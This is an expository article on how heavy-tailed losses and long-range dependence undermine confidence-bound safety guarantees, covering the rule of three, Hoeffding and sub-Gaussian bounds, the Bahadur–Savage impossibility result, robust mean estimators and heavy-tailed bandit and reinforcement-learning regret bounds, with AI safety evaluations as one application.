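# Heavy tails and long-range dependence as threats to confidence-bound safety guarantees

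## What does a confidence-bound safety guarantee promise, and what does it assume?

A confidence bound is a limit, computed from data, that holds for an unknown quantity with at least a stated probability. Drug regulators use such bounds to estimate how common a side effect could be when no trial patient has had it. Banks use related limits on trading losses, and evaluators of AI systems have begun to use confidence bounds to support claims that a system is safe enough to release. Most of these bounds assume that extreme values are very rare, and that observations are independent or soon stop influencing later ones. Heavy tails violate the first assumption, and long-range dependence violates the second. When a bound's assumptions fail, it can be wrong far more often than its stated probability allows.

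Suppose a developer puts an AI system through 3,000 independent test runs, sees no failure, and reports a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. The derivation takes two lines. If each run fails with probability p, all n runs pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The developer rules out every p for which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance, so the upper limit solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

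because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. For 3,000 runs the exact limit is 0.0998%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its place in regulatory practice. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact form for trials too small for the approximation. Up to 31% of patients on initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin permanently lose some hearing. If 7 patients who also receive a protective therapy all keep their hearing, the rate of hearing loss with the therapy is below 31% at 90% confidence. AI evaluations now use the same arithmetic. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that zero harmful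 outputs in 520 prompts, the size of one widely used public test set, bounds the harm rate at 0.57%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for testing AI evaluators, reports 0 false admissions among 20 components, which puts the upper limit on the false-admission rate at 13.9%. That result passes only because the protocol had set its tolerance at 20% beforehand.

The 5% in the example is the failure probability δ, the chance of error that the developer has agreed to accept. It describes the method. If the true failure rate were 0.1% or more, fewer than 5 in 100 test campaigns of this size would come out clean. This is weaker than saying "there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.1%", which would need some prior opinion about the rate. Kaur calculates that it takes 4,602 clean prompts to shift the odds in such an opinion tenfold from a harm rate of 0.1% towards one of 0.05%.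 By the same formula, 3,000 clean prompts shift the odds by a factor of about 4.5, which is useful evidence but hardly proof.

### What the 3,000 clean runs take for granted

The calculation multiplies 3,000 probabilities together, which is valid only if the runs are independent and share one failure probability. If the runs come in 30 batches of 100, and every run in a batch fails whenever one does, the record holds only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Dependence is rarely this complete. Statisticians describe intermediate cases by an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be as informative as the dependent record.

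The guarantee also depends on what counts as a run. By Kaur's account, an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, because the probes are neither independent nor alike. Even a fixed prompt can produce different results when it is repeated. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment that sent models the same prompts repeatedly with the settings unchanged. At temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's answers, about 5.5% of responses were still failures. Estimates of the failure rate were near zero after a few samples and settled only after many more. One sample from each of many prompts can still give a fair average failure rate over those prompts, but it can't establish that any particular prompt is safe.

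The rule also depends on detection, because it counts only failures that somebody noticed. For this reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thorough the search was behind any report of zero events, and how many patients it followed for how long. The detection rate is usually unknown, but when it is known, the correction is simple. If a grader catches half of all failures, "below 0.1%" becomes "below 0.2%".

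Last, the test runs must resemble the use that the claim is about. Kaur describes an extreme case in which all the harm lies in a region of inputs that the test almost never samples but users enter almost all the time. The test then finds no harm, yet the harm rate in use can be close to one. A clean record therefore places no limit on harm in deployment without an assumption that links the test inputs to the real ones. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* accordingly limits its 13.9% to the test's sampling frame and excludes unseen classes of component and shifted conditions.

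### Hoeffding's bound and the sub-Gaussian bound

Many measures of harm are finer than pass or fail. A test may score each answer from 0 to 1 or record what each error cost, and the question becomes how far the average in the record can lie below the true average. Write X₁, …, Xₙ for the losses, X̄ for their average and μ for the true mean. For independent losses that all lie between a and b, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

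μ ≤ X̄ + (b − a) · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

This formula holds for any distribution on the interval, but that generality makes its limits loose. For 3,000 clean runs scored 0 or 1, it gives an upper limit of 2.2%, about 22 times the limit from the rule of three, and it would need about 1.5 million clean runs to reach 0.1%. Rigollet and Hütter (2023) point to the reason in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, their lecture notes for an MIT course. The variance does not appear in the formula, so the limit is no tighter for a loss that hardly ever varies.

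A second bound drops the fixed limits a and b and asks only for thin tails. A loss is sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ² if

E[exp(s(X − μ))] ≤ exp(σ²s²/2) for every real number s,

where E denotes the average over the distribution. In words, large deviations from the mean are at most about as likely as under a normal distribution with variance σ². For independent losses of this kind, with probability at least 1 − δ,

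μ ≤ X̄ + σ · √( 2 ln(1/δ) / n ).

Hoeffding's bound is the special case σ = (b − a)/2, because every variable confined to an interval [a, b] is sub-Gaussian with that factor. Learning theorists call statements of this form "probably approximately correct". They are attractive because the margin grows slowly as the required confidence rises. The margin depends on δ only through the square root of a logarithm, so going from 95% to 99.9% confidence widens it by only about half.

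The proof separates the two assumptions. Let Dᵢ = μ − Xᵢ be the amount by which loss i falls below the mean.

1. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality (a positive quantity exceeds c times its mean with probability at most 1/c) gives P(D₁ + … + Dₙ > nt) ≤ exp(−snt) · E[exp(s(D₁ + … + Dₙ))].
2. Independence turns the average of the product into a product of averages, one factor E[exp(sDᵢ)] for each observation.
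3. The tail condition caps each factor at exp(σ²s²/2).
4. The choice s = t/σ² makes the result as small as possible, namely exp(−nt²/2σ²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin in the bound.

Step 2 relies on the independence assumption and step 3 on the tail assumption. Either can fail while the other holds, and fixing one does not fix the other.

Step 2 still works if independence is weakened to the martingale condition, which requires the expected next error to be zero given everything observed so far. One can average over the last error with the past held fixed, bound that factor by exp(σ²s²/2), and repeat for each earlier error. This gives the same bound as before, provided the tail condition also holds given the past. According to *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020), Hoeffding proved the independent case and observed that the argument extends easily to martingales,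 and Azuma proved the extension in 1967. *A Variant of Azuma's Inequality for Martingales with Subgaussian Tails* (2011) replaces Azuma's fixed limits on each step with sub-Gaussian tails, but its bound has a larger constant.

This helps AI testers because they can choose each new prompt after studying the earlier results. The rule of three still holds as long as every run, given its past, has at least the failure probability that the tester wants to rule out. But the condition does not cover every kind of dependence. Suppose that a faulty component raises the failure rate for weeks at a time. After a string of failures, the expected next result is above the long-run average, so the martingale condition fails for that average. The inequality still bounds the average of the failure probabilities during the test record. If the record happens to cover a period without the fault, that average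 may be a poor guide to the next year's failure rate.

### Tails and moments

Human height has a typical scale. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, gives the tallest and shortest adult men on record as 272 and 57 centimetres, a ratio of 4.8. The ratio for American towns and cities is at least 150,000. City sizes are heavy-tailed: the probability of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential. The usual model is a power law,

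P(X > x) ≈ x^(−α),

where α is the tail index and a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.5, one loss in a thousand exceeds 100 times the minimum and one in a million exceeds 10,000 times the minimum. Under a normal distribution a value 10 standard deviations out practically never occurs.

The tail index α determines which moments exist. The moment of order m is the average of X^m, and for a power law it is finite only when m is smaller than α. A loss with α = 1.5 therefore has a finite mean and an infinite variance, and at α = 1 or below the mean is infinite too. Many theorems need a condition stronger than a finite mean but weaker than a finite variance, so they assume a finite moment of order 1+ε, with ε between 0 and 1. For example, the loss with α = 1.5 satisfies this with ε = 0.4. Any actual record has a finite average, even when the mean is infinite. Newman explains that the averages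 of repeated records never settle, since most are modest but occasionally one is enormous.

Such values are common in nature and society. Newman reports the exponent of the density, which is one larger than the tail index used here. After conversion, most of the natural power laws in that survey have a tail index between 1 and 2, so they have a finite mean but infinite variance. The tail index is 1.3 for American city populations and 0.8 for the intensity of wars. Newman also warns that other skewed distributions can look much like power laws. The sizes of forest fires, for instance, could follow a power law with an exponential cut-off at the top.

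For a power-law loss, E[exp(sX)] is infinite for every positive s, so no value of σ meets the sub-Gaussian definition and step 3 of the proof fails. If the loss cannot be negative, an upper bound on its mean needs only E[exp(−sX)], which never exceeds 1, and the mean square can serve as σ² if it is finite. This still requires a known upper bound on the mean square, and none exists when the tail index is 2 or less. Estimators designed to resist extreme values can work under weaker moment assumptions.

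### Dependence and drift

Dependence over time is short-range or long-range, depending on how quickly the correlation between observations k steps apart falls as k grows. Suppose neighbouring values in each of two series have a correlation of 0.5. In the first series, the correlation halves with each further step, so it is around 10^(−30) at 100 steps, and the correlations over all later steps add up to 1. This is short-range dependence. In the second, the correlation is 0.5 · k^(−0.4), so it is still about 0.08 at 100 steps, and the sum grows without limit. *A brief history of long memory* (Graves, Gramacy and colleagues, 2014) defines long-range dependence, or long memory, by this infinite sum, for series with a finite variance and a distribution that is stable over time.

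Research on long-range dependence began with Harold Hurst, who spent his career in Egypt studying the Nile and needed to know how large a reservoir would have to be to even out the river's flow over many years. If yearly flows are independent, the range of the accumulated surpluses and deficits, measured in standard deviations, should grow with the square root of the length of the record, an exponent of 0.5. In 1951 Hurst examined 690 series, from river levels to tree rings, and found an average exponent of about 0.72. High and low years came in long, irregular stretches. Graves and colleagues consider his estimation method dubious, but Benoît Mandelbrot and James Wallis later used a better one and found significant evidence of long memory in many of the same types of data.

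The exponent is now called the Hurst exponent, H. In the standard model, which Mandelbrot introduced in the 1960s, the correlation at distance k falls like k^(2H−2). H = 1/2 means no long memory, and values nearer 1 mean stronger persistence. The second series above has H = 0.8. Mandelbrot and Wallis named long memory the Joseph effect, after the seven fat and seven lean years, and heavy tails the Noah effect, after the flood. Hurst's river levels had long memory but were close to normally distributed, so thin tails are not evidence of short memory.

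Mixing conditions are a stricter way to say that a process's dependence on its past fades over time. Bradley (2005), in *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions*, sets out a hierarchy of them. The weakest requires that, for any event A in the past and any event B at least n steps later, the largest possible gap between P(A and B) and P(A)·P(B) shrinks to zero as n grows. A moving average of three independent readings meets every condition in the hierarchy, because values three or more steps apart share no reading. *Online Regularized Learning Algorithms in RKHS with β- and φ-Mixing Sequences* (2025) gives the broader example of the standard linear time-series models, known as ARMA, which mix at a geometric rate under mild conditions on their noise. The rate matters for a confidence bound because a proof that a process eventually mixes does not give a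 sample size.

Observations are exchangeable if every reordering of them is equally probable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. Daily temperatures are not exchangeable, because hot days cluster in summer and a random reordering would scatter them across the year.

A process is nonstationary if its distribution changes over time. Suppose a system fails in 0.05% of runs until an update in June and in 0.5% afterwards. A bound computed from the spring record may be correct for the spring but not hold after the update. Such changes are hard to distinguish from long memory. Graves and colleagues report a 1983 proof that a short-memory series with a slow trend can reproduce Hurst's pattern. They also cite the hydrologist Vít Klemeš, who doubted that mathematics could determine whether any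 historical series is stationary. A long period of frequent failures in a log may come from a persistent process that will return to its average, or from a process whose average has changed.

### How often and how badly

A failure indicator is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it does not. Because it is bounded, it cannot be heavy-tailed, and it automatically satisfies Hoeffding's condition. Step 3 of the proof therefore holds whatever the failure consists of, and the threats to a bound on failure frequency are dependence and drift. A heavy tail is also a threat to a bound on average severity, because money lost, records leaked and hours of outage have no natural upper limit.

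Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, shows how little a limit on the first quantity implies about the second. Fix a threshold K and let p be the probability that a loss exceeds it. It is tempting to put the expected loss from such events at K times p. For thin tails that is nearly right when K is large, because a loss that passes a high threshold usually passes it by little. For a power law, the average loss beyond K is α/(α − 1) times K, however high K is. Suppose a test has established that at most 0.1% of runs cost more than $1 million:

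| Tail beyond $1 million | Average loss, given that it exceeds $1 million | Largest expected loss per run from such events |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | little more than $1 million | about $1,000 |
| α = 3 | $1.5 million | $1,500 |
| α = 1.5 | $3 million | $3,000 |
| α = 1.1 | $11 million | $11,000 |
| α ≤ 1 | infinite | infinite |

Every row satisfies the same frequency guarantee. Frequency and severity can even move in opposite directions. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails (2020)* describes how fattening a distribution's tails makes deviations beyond one standard deviation less likely but more consequential. A system judged by how often it exceeds that threshold would look safer as its worst failures became more severe.

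Real losses have a ceiling, since there is only so much money in the world. Taleb accepts this but still treats such variables as unbounded, because a ceiling far above anything in the record makes no practical difference. For example, if the worst possible loss is $1 billion and 3,000 runs have lost nothing, Hoeffding's formula gives a 95% upper limit on the average loss of $22 million per run, which is valid but too high to be useful.

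Whether we measure frequency or severity depends partly on what we count. Any severity becomes a 0-or-1 indicator once someone fixes a threshold, such as the $1 million above. The statistics then no longer capture the severity's tail, although extreme severities can still occur. Conversely, if one faulty update makes thousands of copies of a system fail at once, each failure is a 0 or a 1, but the number of failures per incident is a severity and can have a heavy tail.

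Five kinds of guarantee for AI systems use these ideas. Failure-rate bounds from tests, such as the rule of three, limit how often a system fails, and they assume that the tests are independent and match the conditions of use. Bounds on expected loss limit the average severity of failures and also require a condition on the tail of the loss distribution. Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers and offers coverage, meaning that the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Its basic form needs exchangeable data. In safe exploration, a learning system tries only actions whose estimated risk, plus a confidence margin, stays under a limit, and its choices determine what data it sees next. Run-time limits stop or restrict a deployed system's actions when a running estimate of risk crosses a threshold, which helps only if the estimate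 rises before a large loss occurs.

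## What does a heavy tail do to a bound on average loss, and can a better estimator repair it?

Suppose a system loses $10,000 in one run out of 10,000 and nothing in the rest, so its mean loss is $1 per run. A tester who makes 1,000 independent runs sees no loss with probability 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. The average and standard deviation are then both zero, so the textbook interval (the average plus or minus a multiple of the standard error) has zero width and misses the true mean at any confidence level. In the other 10% of cases, at least one loss appears and the average is at least $10, ten times the true mean.

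This loss takes only two values, so it is not strictly heavy-tailed. Like a heavy-tailed loss, though, it is hard to bound because much of its mean comes from events that a record of ordinary length usually misses. A tester who knows that no loss can exceed $10,000 can still bound the mean. After 1,000 clean runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the frequency of losses, and therefore $30 on the mean. But the tester can't infer that ceiling from the record. A system that lost $10 million in one run out of 10,000 would have a mean loss of $1,000, yet it would produce the same clean record 90% of the time.

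### How much of the mean lies in the worst cases

For a power law the missing part can be calculated. The Pareto distribution is a power law that starts at a minimum loss x₀, so that P(X > x) = (x₀/x)^α. The worst fraction p of losses are those above x₀ · p^(−1/α). When α is above 1, losses beyond any threshold average α/(α − 1) times that threshold, so the worst fraction contributes

p · α/(α − 1) · x₀ · p^(−1/α)

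to the mean. The whole mean is the same expression with p = 1, namely α/(α − 1) · x₀. Dividing one by the other leaves a share of p^(1 − 1/α).

| Tail index α | Share of the mean from the worst 1 in 1,000 | Share from the worst 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 32% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 53% | 28% |

For an exponential loss, which has a thin tail, the worst 1 in 1,000 cases contribute 0.8% of the mean. A loss with α = 3 is hardly worse at this level, but at α = 1.2 these cases contribute about a third of the mean, and a record of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of missing them all. The worst 1 in a million cases still contribute 10% of the mean at α = 1.2, and a record of a million runs has the same 37% chance of missing all of those.

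When such a case does turn up, it can dominate the total. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, illustrates this with an imaginary poll of 50 students. If their heights add up to 300 feet, many of them are probably a little over six feet tall. If their Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000, one of them is probably a celebrity with about a million. Wierman calls the first pattern a conspiracy and the second a catastrophe. Probability theorists know the second as the principle of a single big jump. For Pareto losses and most other common heavy-tailed ones, when t is large,

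P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > t) ≈ n · P(X₁ > t),

which means that a very large total almost always comes from one very large loss.

The principle explains why extra data help so little. Suppose the loss is Pareto with α = 1.5 and a minimum of $1, which gives a mean of $3. For the average of 1,000 runs to be double the true mean, one run has to cost about $3,000 more than usual, which has a probability of about 0.6% by the formula. With 10,000 runs, the single loss has to be ten times larger, but there are ten times as many chances for it to occur, so the probability falls only to about 0.2%. Under a sub-Gaussian bound, ten times the data would reduce the error probability to its tenth power, from 0.6% to about 10^(−22).

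### The price of confidence for the plain average

Suppose that the variance is finite and the tester knows that it is at most σ². Chebyshev's inequality then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the plain average lies within

σ/√(nδ)

of the true mean. The sub-Gaussian margin is σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n). Both shrink with the square root of n, but they respond very differently to δ. With 10,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the margins are 0.045σ and 0.024σ, and a tester might not mind the difference. At δ = 0.0001 they are 1.0σ and 0.043σ. Safety claims about severe harm tend to need a small δ, and so does any procedure that computes thousands of bounds and needs all of them to hold at once.

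A sharper proof for the plain average would not remove this gap, because *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) proves that Chebyshev's dependence on δ is optimal up to a constant factor when only the variance is known. The paper's worst case has the same form as the system at the start of this section, with a loss that is nearly always zero but takes one large value with a small probability. That system's loss has a standard deviation of about $100. In 1,000 runs, the probability of at least one loss is 9.5%, and the average then exceeds the mean by $9 or more. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of such an overshoot at 12.3%. The sub-Gaussian formula with σ = $100 would put it below 1.8%, which is too low by a factor of more than five.

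The overshoot matters when a tester compares two systems, when gains can offset losses, or when a false alarm is costly. An upper limit on a loss that can never be negative is an easier problem, because no single observation can drag the average far down, and the mean square can take the place of σ². If it is at most m, then with probability at least 1 − δ

μ ≤ X̄ + √(2m · ln(1/δ)/n),

which has the good dependence on δ although it uses the plain average. For the system above, m is 10,000, and a clean record of 1,000 runs gives a valid 95% upper limit of $7.70. The same method of proof works with infinite variance. If the moment of order 1+ε is at most u, the margin becomes 2 · u^(1/(1+ε)) · (ln(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)). So for this kind of bound the average itself needs no repair. Everything depends on m or u, and the tester has to get that number from somewhere.

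### Why the data cannot supply the missing number

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that data alone cannot support a useful test of a hypothesis about the mean if the family of possible distributions is broad enough. The theorem applies when every distribution in the family has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members is also a member. No test then does better than a random guess with the same rate of false alarms. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, works through the proof, aiming to show that no useful upper bound exists for the mean of a nonnegative variable without further restrictions on the distributions.

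Suppose that a method uses n losses to compute an upper limit U on the average loss, and that U holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every nonnegative loss with a finite mean.

1. Take any system A and any number M, however large.
2. Construct a system B that behaves like A except that, with a tiny probability π, it incurs a loss so huge that B's mean is above M.
3. With probability (1 − π)^n, a record from B contains no huge loss and looks exactly like a record from A.
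4. The method is valid for B, so U is at least M in a fraction 1 − δ of B's records. It must then be at least M in almost the same fraction of A's records, and the difference vanishes as π shrinks.
5. M was arbitrary, so for system A the limit U is infinite with probability at least 1 − δ, even if A never loses anything.

In a record of 1,000 runs, the probability π of the huge loss could be one in a billion per run, and the loss could be $10^15. That adds $1 million to the mean, but only one such record in a million would contain the loss.

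Bahadur and Savage let the tester use randomness and decide from the results when to stop, but neither helps. Assuming finite variance doesn't help either, because B's variance is also finite. Excluding B requires a number, such as a ceiling on the loss or a limit on its variance. Estimating that number from the record fails for the same reason. Chen includes the corollary that the variance is "uncontrollable": for any quantity computed from the data, some distribution in the family gives that quantity an arbitrarily small chance of exceeding the variance.

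When losses cannot be negative, the impossibility applies only to upper bounds on the mean. A tester can cap every loss at, say, $1,000, apply Hoeffding's inequality to the capped values, and obtain a valid lower limit on the true mean with no assumption about the tail. Test data alone can therefore establish that a system's average loss is high, but not that it is low.

### Truncated mean, median-of-means and Catoni's estimator

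Once a tester accepts a moment bound, a better estimator can remove most of the penalty for a small δ in both directions. One such bound is that the average of |X|^(1+ε) is at most u, for some ε between 0 and 1. Bubeck and colleagues compare three estimators.

The truncated mean replaces extreme observations by zero before averaging. For observation number t the cut-off is

B = (u · t / ln(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)),

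so it rises as data accumulate. The error has two parts. Removing values above B shifts the expected result by at most u/B^ε, and this bias falls as B rises. The remaining values are bounded, so a standard inequality for bounded variables limits their random fluctuation, which grows with B. The cut-off makes both parts shrink at the same speed, and on either side of the true mean the error exceeds

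4 · u^(1/(1+ε)) · (ln(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε))

with probability at most δ.

Truncation is centred on zero, so adding the same constant to every observation can change the conclusion. The median-of-means estimator avoids this problem. It divides the data into k equal blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the block averages. Bubeck and colleagues set k at about 8 ln(1/δ) + 1, which gives 74 blocks of 135 observations for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.0001. By a Chebyshev-type inequality, each block average overshoots the mean by more than a certain margin with probability at most 1/4. The median overshoots by that much only if at least half of the block averages do. Because the blocks are independent, the probability of this is at most exp(−k/8), which is about δ. A single enormous loss affects only one of the 74 block averages, so it barely moves the median.

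Olivier Catoni's estimator gives each observation an influence that grows more and more slowly with its distance from the centre. It is the value m that solves

ψ(s(X₁ − m)) + … + ψ(s(Xₙ − m)) = 0,

where s sets the scale. With ψ(x) = x the solution would be the plain average. Catoni instead allows functions such as ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x, with its mirror image for negative x. An observation 100 scaled units above the centre then counts as about 8.5. The logarithm also rescues the step of the sub-Gaussian proof that a heavy tail breaks. The exponential cancels the logarithm and leaves at most 1 + x + x²/2, whose average involves only the mean and the variance.

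For a finite variance, 10,000 observations and δ = 0.0001, the margins with the constants that Bubeck and colleagues give are as follows.

| Estimator | What the tester must know | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Variance at most σ² | 1.0σ |
| Median-of-means | Variance at most σ² | 0.42σ |
| Truncated mean | Mean square at most u | 0.12√u |
| Catoni's estimator | Variance at most σ² | 0.061σ |
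| Plain average, sub-Gaussian loss | Variance factor σ² | 0.043σ |

Catoni's estimator substantially repairs the bound. It comes within a factor of 1.5 of the sub-Gaussian margin and assumes nothing about the tail except its variance. But all three estimators depend on δ, so the tester has to choose δ before computing them. For 99% confidence, the same data go into 37 blocks instead of 74, which changes the estimate itself. Wierman notes that the dependence on δ is unavoidable.

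When the variance is infinite, the truncated mean and median-of-means still work, but their margins shrink like n^(−ε/(1+ε)) instead of n^(−1/2). Halving the margin takes 4 times as many runs at ε = 1, 8 times as many at ε = 0.5 and 64 times as many at ε = 0.2. The Pareto calculation suggests why no estimator avoids this slower rate. The worst 1/n of cases, which n runs often miss, account for a fraction n^(−(1 − 1/α)) of the mean, which equals n^(−ε/(1+ε)) when α = 1+ε.

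A Pareto loss with tail index α has finite moments only of orders below α, so a theorem that assumes a moment bound applies only at an order slightly below α and gives a slightly slower rate. In *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees*, Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues (2026) recover the full rate for α between 1 and 2 in a related problem, training models with random gradient steps that are shortened when they exceed a set length. Instead of a moment bound, they assume that the tail probability at x is at most a constant times x^(−α).

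### Choosing between options with heavy-tailed rewards

Bubeck and colleagues developed these margins for bandits. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among K options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Its regret is the reward it gives up by not always choosing the best arm. The usual method, upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a margin to each arm's estimated reward and picks the arm with the highest total. The learner therefore chooses arms that look good or that it has hardly tried.

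Robust UCB keeps this rule and replaces the plain average by a robust estimate, with δ = 1/t² in round t. A worse arm can win a round only if the best arm's upper bound lies below its true mean, or the worse arm's estimate is too high by more than its margin, or the learner has not yet tried the worse arm often enough for its margin to be small. The first two events are rare by construction. The third stops occurring once the number of tries reaches a multiple of ln(n)/Δ^((1+ε)/ε), where Δ is the gap between that arm's mean reward and the best one. With v as the limit on the central moment of order 1+ε and c as the estimator's constant, the total regret after n rounds is at most

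the sum over worse arms of 2c · (v/Δ)^(1/ε) · ln n + 5Δ.

At ε = 1 this has the same order as the best possible result for bounded rewards, which Bubeck and colleagues call remarkable because they assume only a finite variance. Below ε = 1, the learner tries the worse arm far more often when the gap Δ is small. For Δ = 0.1, ignoring constants, the number of tries is about the logarithm multiplied by 100 at ε = 1, by 1,000 at ε = 0.5 and by a million at ε = 0.2.

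They also prove that no algorithm can avoid this increase in regret. Their example has two arms that almost always give zero reward and occasionally give the same large reward, one of them slightly more often. An algorithm can tell them apart only by counting the rare rewards. On this problem, any algorithm that does reasonably well on every problem with this moment bound has a regret of at least about 0.4 · ln(n)/Δ^(1/ε). If the gap Δ may depend on n, the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least 0.01 · K^(ε/(1+ε)) · n^(1/(1+ε)), and robust UCB matches this except for a power of ln n. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Heavy Tailed Rewards*, showed that the extra logarithm is a real defect of robust UCB and removed it with an algorithm that explores by adding random perturbations to its estimates.

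The repair also works in reinforcement learning, where each action affects the state in which the learner acts next. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhuang and Sui, 2021) starts from UCRL2, an algorithm that keeps confidence intervals for the rewards and for the probabilities of moving between states. If the algorithm estimates heavy-tailed rewards with a plain average, the usual sub-Gaussian intervals are too narrow to be valid. Widening them enough to be valid makes them grow with time, because the analysis needs a smaller δ for a longer run and the plain average's interval widens quickly as δ shrinks, so the algorithm eventually explores at random. The modified version, Heavy-UCRL2, uses a robust estimate for the rewards and leaves the transition intervals unchanged.

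For S states, A actions, T steps and a diameter D (the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect), its regret is of order

D · S · √(A·T) + (S·A·T)^(1/(1+ε)),

up to logarithms and the scale of the rewards. The first term is the cost of learning how the environment moves, and the second is the cost of learning the rewards. In standard theory the rewards are the easy part, and most analyses treat them as known. With infinite variance the second term grows faster and eventually dominates. At ε = 0.5 it grows like T^(2/3), against T^(1/2) for the first.

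Zhuang and Sui also modify Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action without a model of the environment. They set any reward above a growing cut-off to zero and add a larger bonus for exploration. Both algorithms beat the standard versions in their simulations. Heavy-DQN, their extension to deep networks, replaces the moment bound in the cut-off with a constant chosen for each environment. The regret proofs for the other two algorithms do not cover this change.

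### What happens when the moment bound is unknown

Every margin so far contains ε and u, or a variance limit in their place, but some of the estimators do not. Median-of-means requires only the data and δ, but the tester still needs ε and u to say how far the estimate may lie from the truth. Similarly, the estimator of Lee and colleagues requires the moment order but no moment bound. Its error probability falls exponentially, but the formula for that probability contains the unknown moment.

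Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2023) proved in *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* that not knowing ε or u also hurts learning algorithms, even though they only need to choose well and don't have to report a number. Take two problems with the same ε whose moment bounds differ by some ratio. Any algorithm that doesn't know which problem it faces has regret above the known-u rate on at least one of them, by a factor that grows as a power of the ratio. At ε = 1 the power is 1/4, so a ratio of 10,000 gives a factor of about 10. Because the ratio can be arbitrarily large, so can the factor. For an unknown ε, they found a gap of at least T^(1/16), where T is the number of rounds. This is only about 2.4 at a million rounds, before constants, but it grows without limit as T increases.

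In *Bandit algorithms*, Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2020) proved that algorithms with logarithmic regret are always fragile when their assumed tail is wrong. They also designed algorithms that need no tail parameters and come arbitrarily close to logarithmic regret. But according to Genalti and colleagues, those guarantees hold only after a number of rounds that depends on ε and u. A user who doesn't know the tail therefore can't tell when the guarantees take effect.

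The newest results settle how large the price is. Genalti and Metelli (2026), in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, study an algorithm that tries every arm in turn for a fixed period, estimates each by median-of-means, and then commits to the best. It never uses u. Up to logarithms, its regret and that of robust UCB, which needs both ε and u, grow like these powers of the number of rounds T:

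| ε | Robust UCB, ε and u known | New algorithm, only ε known | New algorithm, neither known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.50 | T^0.67 | T^0.67 |
| 0.5 | T^0.67 | T^0.75 | T^0.78 |
| 0.2 | T^0.83 | T^0.86 | T^0.89 |

With finite variance, going from T^0.50 to T^0.67 over a million rounds raises the regret from the order of 1,000 to the order of 10,000. Genalti and Metelli prove that an algorithm that is not given u can lower its worst-case regret further only by doing worse on easy problems. The cause is again a rare extreme value, this time a gain instead of a loss. An arm that has given small rewards so far may still give an enormous one, and an algorithm with no limit on reward size has to keep trying it.

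In the last column, the regret per round eventually goes to zero for every fixed ε above zero. But Genalti and Metelli also prove that for every number of rounds T, there is a tail heavy enough to make the regret, measured in units of the rewards' own scale, proportional to T. So nobody can name in advance a number of rounds after which the learner will have done well whatever the tail. Even for a fixed ε, the regret bound is a multiple of u^(1/(1+ε)), so it gives no figure in dollars without a value for u. A learner can therefore adapt to an unknown tail without anyone being able to certify how well it has done, which agrees with Bahadur and Savage.

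One assumption restores the full rate even when ε and u are unknown. Genalti and colleagues take it from earlier work and call it truncated non-positivity. The best arm may have extreme rewards in both directions, but for every cut-off M, its rewards larger than M in absolute value must average zero or less. Discarding the extremes then can't make the best arm look worse than it is, and the data alone yield a valid upper limit on its mean reward. Their algorithm, AdaR-UCB, uses half of each arm's data to find a cut-off and the other half to compute the average. It performs nearly as well as algorithms that are given both parameters.

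This success does not transfer to safety claims, which need an upper limit on the loss. If the reward is minus a loss, the condition holds automatically, but an upper limit on the reward is a lower limit on the loss. That limit shows how good an option might be, which is what exploration needs. An upper limit on the loss would need the opposite condition, that large losses contribute nothing to the mean. For losses that cannot be negative, this amounts to assuming that there are no large losses. Genalti and Metelli leave open which assumption is the weakest that would restore the full rate.

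### What truncation removes

For losses that can't be negative, truncation can only lower the estimate. For the system that loses $10,000 once in 10,000 runs, with u = 10,000 for the mean square, 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the cut-off never rises above about $1,830. The truncated mean is therefore zero even when the record includes a $10,000 loss. The upper limit is still valid, since the margin adds $22 and the true mean is $1, but that margin is calculated from the assumed u, not from the losses observed in the runs.

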